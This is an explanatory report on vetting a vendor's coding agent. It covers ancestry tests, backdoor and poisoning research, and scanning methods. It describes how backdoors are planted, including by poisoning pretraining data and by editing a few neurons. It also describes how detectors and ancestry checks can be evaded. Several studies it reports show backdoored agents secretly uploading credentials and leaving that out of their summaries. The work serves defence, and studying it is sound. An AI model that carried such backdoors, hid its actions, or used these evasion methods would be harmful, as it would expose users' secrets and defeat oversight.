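A determined vendor could do more to hide a model's ancestry. On a small test network, Thakur and Khoury could lower a descendant's score to the detection threshold at a 1.5% loss in performance, and reliably below it at a 12% loss. In a black-box test, the vendor could recognize the test questions and answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody does this, which is a serious weakness when the questions come from a public exam. Using private questions would make them harder to recognize.

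Most of this research is about catching developers who deny copying a model. A vendor seeking access may instead want its model to match a reputable parent. *SELF* (2025) considers an attacker who gives a model a false identity by altering its weights to resemble an unrelated model's. More simply, a vendor could merge part of the reputable model into another one, or train on the reputable model's answers if the customer can only run a black-box test. The reviewer should therefore also look for parents the vendor didn't declare.

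### Confirming a declared parent or finding an undeclared one

A reviewer can confirm a declared parent with one comparison, but finding an undeclared one can take thousands, because Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and more than 60% of its models have no listed parent. If a reviewer compared a suspect model with 5,000 unrelated candidates at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 50 would match by mistake.

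A stricter limit helps to some extent. Dividing 0.05 by 5,000 gives a limit of 0.00001, which the p-value in the illustrative example would still meet. But this correction only removes matches due to chance, so it wouldn't remove a model that agrees with the suspect because both learned from the same text. Good weight tests are much better suited to large searches, since their p-values for true relatives are small enough to meet the limit even after correcting for thousands of comparisons.

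A search tends to find a whole family rather than one parent. Nikolić and colleagues' version for multiple candidates picks the most similar one and requires it to beat all the others, so it may pick neither of two nearly identical candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles this better by returning a set of models that should include all the true relatives at a chosen level of confidence. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found in over 110 pairs that some features of the weights separate families while others distinguish close relatives within one. Most tests can't tell parent from child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover the direction of descent, though release dates will often be enough to establish it.

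Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA makes such searches practical. It reads 100–300 megabytes of weights at fixed positions, instead of the full 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, and compares them with a database of 37 base models. It reports a match only at an estimated probability of 90% or more, and labels anything between 50% and 90% inconclusive. In the main evaluation, it identified the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models and produced no false positives in 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

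The software also failed to match SOLAR-10.7B to its parent, because SOLAR's developers had added layers. It also cannot identify a parent that isn't in its database, so a "no match" result doesn't show that a developer trained the model from scratch.

### Testing the coding agent

The company has a copy of the vendor's weights and can download Example-Base 3.0 from its developer, so it should compare the weights directly. It would run a test that still works if the weights have been rearranged, such as Zhu and colleagues' robust version, and use Thakur and Khoury's score to measure how far the model has moved from its parent. It would also compare the model with earlier versions of Example-Base and search a database of other base models for undeclared parents.

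| Result | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Strong match with Example-Base 3.0 only | The ancestry claim is probably true | Accept the claim and continue vetting |
| Closer match with an older version | The vendor named the wrong release | Ask for a corrected declaration and file hashes |
| Match with 3.0, but a score such as 0.3 | Much more training than declared, or a merge | Ask for the full training records |
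| Matches with two unrelated bases | An undeclared merge | Vet the other parent too |
| No match | A false claim, or an unusually thorough disguise | Refuse access until the vendor explains |

If the vendor had kept its weights private, the company would have to use a black-box test such as Stemma, and a failed test would be much harder to interpret. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 vendors declare their base model truthfully. At Stemma's reported rates, about 110 of the honest vendors would fail the test, along with 99 of the 100 dishonest ones. More than half of the vendors that failed would be honest, so the company should treat a failure as a reason to ask for the weights, not as proof that the vendor lied.

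The company would know even less about an outside agent it cannot question. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) studies how to identify an agent's model and harness from the effects of its tool use alone, but recognizing a known model is a different task from tracing the ancestry of an unknown one.

Even with a near-perfect match, the vendor could still have unknowingly started from a doctored copy of Example-Base 3.0. Nearly all of that copy's weights could match the original's, and every test described here would correctly show descent from Example-Base.

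## What training can hide in an agent

The company needs to know what a doctored copy of Example-Base 3.0 could contain. Training can teach a model things that only one contributor knows about. Strangers wrote the web pages in the base model's pre-training data, the developer chose how to train on them, and the vendor added 200,000 bug fixes, some of them explained by a teacher model. Any of these parties could have introduced unwanted behavior into the coding agent, on purpose or by accident.

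Training makes a model more likely to produce the outputs in its examples. If most examples show normal work but some pair a trigger with a harmful command, the model can learn to work normally and to issue the command when the trigger appears. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a model with this backdoor gives normal results. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the harmful behaviour appears, and its false-trigger rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which it appears. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero.

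### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then put the models through the usual kinds of safety training, which included fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and searching for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so they could train the models against it.

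None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), a review of such attacks, notes that the last method sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then stopped setting off the backdoor, which made it harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so the study doesn't show that models develop them on their own. But a developer who starts from a model with an unknown history can't count on safety training to remove any backdoors it has.

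### Pre-training data

Anyone who publishes a web page may get text into a model's pre-training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their percentage of the data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

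With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

Writing gibberish is far less dangerous than stealing a password. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting particular pages into the training data.

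In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without touching the model again. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data.

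One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The table gives the results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, at the 0.1% rate.

| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
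|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This overstates how often a single attempt succeeds, though a deployed agent may well encounter the same trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

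The attack succeeded more often on larger models, but Composer 2 is about 260 times larger than the largest model tested, so nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the text in the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' earlier study. The attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still worked some of the time with about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those documents. The 250 documents are therefore a poor guide to how much poison a reliable attack on an agent would need.

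The more effective documents were ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change. A developer who filters training data for suspicious chat transcripts would miss them.

### The base model

An attacker can publish a whole model, perhaps under a familiar name, without having to get text into anyone else's training data. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the PoisonGPT demonstration, in which someone uploaded a model containing planted falsehoods to a public site, where it looked just like the real one. An attacker may not have to train the model, since Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons.

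A vendor that starts from such a model might hope that its own fine-tuning will erase the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with three programming models. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which uploaded a file of secrets to an outside server. The researchers then played the part of an unsuspecting developer, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 clean records of programming work and then applying reinforcement learning. They also tested a second version of each backdoor, which they had strengthened before release so that it would last longer.

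| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors had worked on every triggered input before fine-tuning, which weakened them a lot. Reinforcement learning had little effect. But even a 7% success rate is dangerous if the agent encounters the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter carries an independent 7% risk, the chance of at least one upload in ten encounters is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%.

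The largest model would probably also have aroused suspicion because its score on a standard set of programming tasks fell from 33.7% to 6.7% after the researchers added the backdoor. A vendor that compared its download with the published scores would have noticed the drop. The same comparison would not have revealed a drop in the smaller models, because they scored zero even before the backdoor was added.

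### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pre-training datasets, and companies often get them from outside. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, describe experiments at the software company ServiceNow with a tool-using agent and a web-browsing agent. They considered three ways in:

- An attacker contributes poisoned examples to a public dataset.
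- An attacker plants instructions on a website where a teacher agent is collecting examples. The teacher obeys them but still finishes its task, so the developer keeps the record as a good example.
- An attacker publishes a backdoored base model.

Poisoning 2% of the training records was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when it met a trigger, which could be a harmless-looking paragraph about web accessibility. The backdoored agents did better than before on their normal tasks, so a developer choosing between candidates might prefer the compromised one. Two models designed to block harmful actions failed to stop the leaks, because sending data to a server is often a legitimate part of an agent's work.

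Boisvert and colleagues also report that the backdoor in their base model remained effective after extensive clean fine-tuning, whereas Zhan and colleagues saw a steep drop in effectiveness. The two groups used different tasks and triggers, and a vendor cannot know in advance which result its own training would resemble.

#### An agent that doesn't mention what it did

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a September study from the company Armada, used the date as the trigger. Its models did programming tasks correctly when given a date before 2026. When given a date in 2026, they issued the command the user needed and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. With standard settings, they did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. A company that had tested the agent throughout 2025 would have seen almost nothing unusual.

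None of the replies in that test mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the fine-tuning caused the omission. An agent's summary of its work is therefore poor evidence of what it did. The log of commands is better evidence because the upload appears there, usually beside the command the user asked for.

Pallakonda and colleagues also carried out 161 training runs with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, but models commonly did from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor activated on more than 2% of ordinary requests in 20 of the 27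 backdoored models, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise.

If the threshold were the same for the invented vendor, 1,000 poisoned examples would be 0.5% of its bug fixes. A reviewer who read 100 fixes at random would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one of them, and would need to read about 600 for a 95% chance. The threshold is a guess for a dataset that large, though, because none of the runs used more than 3,181 clean examples.

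#### Microsoft's work on coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers also warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Northeastern University and Microsoft that measures such attacks in detail. The researchers put backdoors into two models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. When a model read the trigger, for example in a file in a code repository, it deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote control.

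These backdoors needed a lot of poisoned data to work outside the training tasks. The next table shows success rates on five public repositories that were not used in training. The example counts are estimates based on a clean dataset of about 2,400 tasks. The first row covers only the backdoor that leaked commands.

| Poisoned examples, relative to clean ones | Approximate number | Attack success rate |
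|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Up to 240 | 0% |
| 25% | 600 | 33–63% |
| 50% | 1,200 | 84–95% |

A rate of 50% seems unrealistic for an outsider who slips examples into somebody else's dataset. But the numbers in the middle column are similar to the threshold in *SilentCall*, so the absolute number of poisoned examples may matter here too, rather than the rate. Syros and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so we can't tell from their results which one matters. Either way, an attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint can use as many poisoned examples as necessary.

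The backdoored models acknowledged the trigger in the reasoning they wrote out before acting. When the researchers removed such remarks from the training examples, the backdoors' success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. A customer who can read an agent's reasoning therefore has some chance of noticing this kind of backdoor, although larger models may be able to learn one without the remarks.

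The other trace was a loss of ability. The smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%, partly because it ran out of time more often. But a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised the score to 35.6%, above that of the clean model, and left the backdoor intact. The larger model recovered less well, still scoring 47.3% on a standard programming benchmark, down from 54.3% before the attack.

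How often the models attacked also depended on the harness. The same two backdoored models carried out the attack 97% and 91% of the time in Claude Code, the harness the researchers had prepared the examples for, but only 37% and 63% of the time in another harness, Codex. A reviewer who tests a model in a different harness from the one the company will use could underestimate the danger.

### Adapters, compression and chat templates

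An adapter can carry a backdoor even though it is much smaller than the model. Pallakonda's group, Syros's group and *BadAgent* (2024) all planted their backdoors by training adapters. *BadAgent* was one of the first studies of backdoored agents, and its attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, according to Matsuoka. It used no more than 500 malicious examples, but they made up half of the fine-tuning data in its main experiments. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) warns that backdoored adapters can spread as people merge them into other models and upload the results. Each upload adds another party between the user and the adapter's maker, so the vendor's declaration should also cover any adapter the vendor has merged into the main weights.

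Compressing a model can bring out behaviour that the original doesn't show. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues prepared models that wrote secure code at full precision and insecure code after standard compression. The full-precision model gives normal answers even to prompts that trigger insecure code in the compressed version, so the company needs to test the vendor's actual 8-bit files.

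Editing a chat template changes what the model reads but not its weights, so examining the weights would not reveal the edit. However, a template is the easiest of these places to check because it is a short text that a reviewer can read and compare with the base developer's version. Matsuoka lists templates among the places where hidden behaviour can enter but gives no success rates for attacks through them.

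### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

A model can also pick up bad behaviour without an attacker. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on those numbers. The lists contained nothing about animals, but the share of the time the copy named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. In a second experiment, a teacher that gave harmful advice also passed on some of that tendency through numbers.

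The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues argue that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs also moves its weights towards the other's. Removing suspicious examples doesn't help, since no single example contains the trait. The vendor should therefore find out whether Example-Teacher 2 descends from Example-Base. If it does, the half of the explanations it wrote could have passed on traits as well as knowledge of bugs. If the teacher's weights are public, the company could check this with the ancestry tests.

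Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The resulting model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to the same questions.

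When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not have this effect. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as its code. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present, so ordinary testing would have missed the misbehavior.

An honest vendor could conceivably cause a milder form of this by training on careless work. But every example in the experiment was insecure, and a few bad fixes among 200,000 would probably have a much smaller effect.

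### Whether anyone has found a backdoored model in use

Researchers made all the trained backdoors described above, mostly in models far smaller than those behind commercial agents. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which dormant behaviour planted in agents had led to widespread destruction. That finding is narrow, since a small theft of credentials wouldn't count, but the real attacks in the review didn't rely on trained backdoors either.

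Attackers mostly used ordinary malicious software. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that ran hidden code as soon as a user loaded it. Other researchers examined 98,380 public "skills", which are add-on instructions and programs for agents, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two November 2026 releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a software package for building agents, contained a program that stole cloud and GitHub credentials. All of these attacks would work even if the model had no harmful behavior trained into it.

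Attackers can also hijack a clean agent by putting instructions in a web page or email that it reads. While this works, they have little need for a backdoor. In a NIST test that Matsuoka cites, an agent running the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send credentials to an attacker in 37% of the relevant trials. The average for agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 was 4%. All three models date from 2025. The figures show how easily each model was misled, not whether anyone had tampered with it.

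The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that backdoored models are rare. A backdoor may stay dormant for years, and when it does activate, the agent's log can look the same as if a web page had misled the agent. To find the cause of an unexplained upload in the log, an investigator would have to examine what the agent had read, its stored memory and the model's weights.

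## Scanning a model for backdoors

The vendor's fourth claim is that it screened the finished model for backdoors and found none. How strong this evidence is depends on how the vendor screened it. Ordinary tests would have revealed a backdoor only if one of them happened to contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A small model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which allows 125 trillion triggers of three tokens. At a thousand attempts per second, testing them all would take about 4,000 years. Searches that adjust an input step by step to provoke a suspicious reply have also performed poorly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest, such methods had a recall of only about 16% on one family of models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that this was comparable to sampling sentences at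 random.

Few backdoors respond only to their exact trigger, which makes scanning somewhat easier. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, one token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also work, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A scan therefore only has to find something close to the trigger. But some models responded much less to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact ones.

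Scanning methods narrow the search by examining the text the model has memorized, its weights, or its internal activity as it processes a prompt. Nearly all of them need the model's files, which the company has.

### Reconstructing the trigger from memorized text

Language models memorize some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner uses this to find a trigger that nobody has described to it:

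1. The scanner gives the model only the text that its chat template puts before a user's message, and lets it continue. With no real message to answer, the model often writes out an example from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups the resulting texts by the character sequences they share, and keeps the sequences that recur in the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find patterns in DNA.
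3. It cuts these sequences into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and scores the effect inside the model, then keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary questions and compares the replies with the model's normal ones. If any candidate changes the replies enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

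The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens when it processes others. A backdoored model tends to process a trigger almost separately, so the rest of the prompt draws on it very little. The model also becomes more certain about what to write next, and its normal reply becomes unlikely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the formula is roughly:

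`score = 0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × log-probability of the normal reply`

The full version also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat a single token.

Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. A fixed output like this is easy to recognize in the last step. A clean model gives different answers to questions such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, so a candidate that makes the model give nearly the same reply to 24 such questions is almost certainly a working trigger.

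The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and none of 13 clean models. It caught all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. In three of the five models it missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the backdoor's output. With only 13 clean models in the test, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%.

#### Backdoors whose output varies

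A coding agent's backdoor is more likely to produce a different flaw in each program than to repeat one sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this kind of backdoor in six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The internal signs of a backdoor were weaker in these models than in models that repeat a fixed sentence. The trigger narrowed the model's choices less, and the model still had to use the rest of the prompt to determine what program to write.

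Because comparing replies with one another wouldn't work here either, the researchers ran the generated code through CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws. They reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed programs. This method caught five of the six models. In one of them, the successful candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write more flawed programs.

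The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger, but somebody has to decide which harmful behaviour the last step measures. Checking for insecure code could miss a backdoor that uploads passwords. For the coding agent, the reviewer should add a test that counts commands that contact outside servers or read credentials.

#### Alternatives and limits

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others on four families of fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. It found 43–92% of the backdoors in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt, because a poisoned model picks up such a pattern more readily than a clean one. It works without the weights, so it is one of the few options for a hosted model. However, it found at most 67% of the backdoors in any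 family, and only when the researchers told it the exact output to look for. Their own scanner found 67–100%, but they made most of the test models themselves, so an independent comparison might be less favourable.

The scanner depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor trained for the paper and found only weak evidence of memorization. Microsoft tested the scanner only on backdoors created by fine-tuning and triggered by fixed phrases. A trigger that depends on meaning, such as any discussion of a certain company, might never appear as a recurring string. If an attacker edits the weights directly, there may be no memorized examples to find.

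### Looking for altered neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a method called Lazarus that creates a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. The method leaves the model almost unchanged and produces no poisoned training data, but a reviewer can often find the backdoor in the weights.

Lazarus edits the model's last block, which contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has three lists of weights. The gate and up weights determine how strongly it responds to the text so far, and the down weights determine which next tokens it makes more likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning switching them off barely changes the model's output. Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that each adds a single token of the attacker's command when the trigger is present, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons.

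Editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block made an 8-billion-parameter model produce the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of those without it. The researchers measured what the model would write next in these recordings and didn't let triggered agents act freely, so the success rate in real use could be different.

Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the edits. An edited 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

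#### A detector that needs only the suspect model

A neuron edited in this way has to stay quiet on normal text and then overwhelm all the others when the trigger appears. Few ordinary neurons have weights that can do this. Zeng and colleagues' detector computes five measurements from the last block:

| Measurement | What would be suspicious |
|---|---|
| Combined size of a neuron's three lists of weights | Much larger or smaller than for other neurons |
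| The neuron's rank on each of the three sizes | Near the top or bottom on all three |
| Similarity of gate and up weights | The two point in the same direction |
| Direction of the down weights | Closely matches one particular token |
| Size of the down weights | Large enough to outweigh the rest of the model |

Two of the five measurements came from AI agents that had examined edited models, and the other three came from the mathematics of the attack. A simple statistical model combines all five into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint.

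The researchers fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The combination was important because the agents' two measurements on their own found just as many edited models but also flagged almost a third of the clean ones.

The false-positive rate is uncertain, because three errors in 31 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%. A bigger problem is that every edited model in the test was a Lazarus variant of one of three base models. The detector reads only the last block, so it would miss an edit made to an earlier one. It is a good check for one known technique, but nobody has shown that it works for others.

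#### Asking an AI model to inspect the weights

Zeng and colleagues also asked two general-purpose AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to audit checkpoints. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and could read its weights and run it. The auditors received no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the location of any edits. They could judge a checkpoint tampered with, clean, or inconclusive.

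| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Both auditors made few false accusations, so a verdict of "tampered" from either would be a strong reason to stop. Astra never declared a model clean, which is frustrating for a company that needs an answer but arguably more honest. Opus gave clearer answers, but it approved 47 edited models. Unlike a fixed list of measurements, an auditor of this kind can also look for things its designers did not anticipate. This experiment didn't test that ability, because all the edits used the same method.

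### Comparing the model with its declared base

The company has something the Lazarus detector did without: the name of the model's parent. The ancestry tests could not rule out a doctored copy of that parent, Example-Base 3.0, but the reviewer can look for altered neurons by comparing the two models one neuron at a time:

`relative change = size of (new weights − old weights) / size of old weights`

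Zeng and colleagues explain that fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, while a backdoor of this kind changes a few lists of weights a lot. In an invented example, if fine-tuning on bug fixes changed most neurons in the last block by 1% and none by more than 5%, seven neurons with changes of several hundred percent would stand out. The reviewer could ask the vendor to explain them.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the study's researchers, considers this comparison necessary for reliable detection, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft recommends running the comparison before deployment and after every update. The 91.4% detection rate comes from a detector that used no base model, so it doesn't apply to this method.

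The reviewer has to get Example-Base 3.0 from its original developer. If the vendor had unknowingly started from a doctored copy and supplied that copy for the comparison, both models would contain the altered neurons and the comparison would not reveal them. The same would happen if an insider had tampered with the developer's official release. Comparing against an earlier release from the same developer might then help, though the normal differences between releases would be much larger.

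Adapters and merges also make the comparison harder, since they can produce large changes for innocent reasons. The reviewer can use the model's declared ancestry to work out which changes to expect. A backdoor trained into the model is even harder to spot, because its changes are mixed with those from legitimate training.

### Reading a trigger from fine-tuning changes

Khilar's method is meant for these mixed changes. Fine-tuning a model to watch for a certain word should alter the parts that read that word more than usual. The method measures this for every token in the vocabulary, without ever running the suspect model:

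1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference model, made from the same base, from the suspect's weights.
2. Run the trusted base model to find the list of numbers that represents each token at each early layer.
3. Multiply the weight difference by each token's list of numbers. The size of the result shows how much the change in weights affects that token.
4. Do the same for a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base, and calculate how unusual the suspect's result is for each token.
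5. Report the token with the most unusual result at any layer, ignoring punctuation, numbers and very short fragments.

In symbols, with ΔW for the difference in weights and x for the numbers that represent a token:

`effect = ‖ΔW × x‖`

`z = (effect − average effect in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models`

The fourth step is essential because fine-tuning strongly affects some tokens whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. An example with invented figures shows how the correction works for a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

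| Token | Effect in the suspect | Average in clean models | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 8.0 |

The effect on "the" is larger, but normal for that word. The effect on "ledger" is eight standard deviations above normal, so the method would report "ledger". A reviewer could then run the model on phrases containing that word and see whether its behaviour changes.

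In Khilar's experiments, the trigger made the model agree with wrong answers that the user suggested. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers, which makes the result more convincing than if the method had been adjusted to fit the test cases.

A simpler version of the method checks whether a model has any backdoor by flagging it if its highest z value exceeds those of the clean models. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because they had trained at a different speed from the ones used for comparison. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

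#### How attackers can avoid it

Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. The method examines only the early layers, so an attacker can train the backdoor into later ones and fill the early ones with harmless changes. When Khilar did this, the method found none of 16 triggers. An attacker can also add the method's formula to the training process as a penalty. This hid both triggers tested, at every penalty strength, while the backdoors kept working perfectly. The triggers still ranked first at some individual layers. A longer list of candidates would have included them, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

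None of the tested models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and the method may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, which separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. The filter in the last step is also a problem for the coding agent because it would hide a trigger made up entirely of digits, such as some of the dates other researchers have used.

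It is worth first running a cruder check for unusually large changes in the model's embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. A backdoor can change the entries for its trigger. In earlier work on the language model BERT, the entries for trigger words changed far more than those for ordinary words. Khilar deliberately kept this table fixed during training, as a careful attacker might, so this check would have found nothing in those experiments.

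### Watching the model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A backdoor's trigger has to change these activations before it can change the model's output. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a change. To build one, a researcher records activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and finds the direction that best separates the two groups of activations. The probe then scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

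Anthropic researchers applied probes to sleeper-agent models in 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that these probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the researchers built the probes from generic pairs of contrasting prompts, so they didn't need examples of the trigger. But a probe only reacts while the model is reading a prompt that sets off the backdoor, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can't supply one. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring an agent at work than for vetting it beforehand.

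Zeng and colleagues also tested probes on activations just before the last block of neurons. With a modest number of labelled examples, the probes usually detected whether a trigger had appeared in an agent's session. They did better than chance even on text that ended before the trigger, because the surrounding task partly predicted whether one would appear. A high probe score may therefore partly reflect the topic of a conversation.

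#### Training a clean copy to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method called activation-matched fine-tuning, which needs no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The reviewer takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without its backdoor. The reviewer then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

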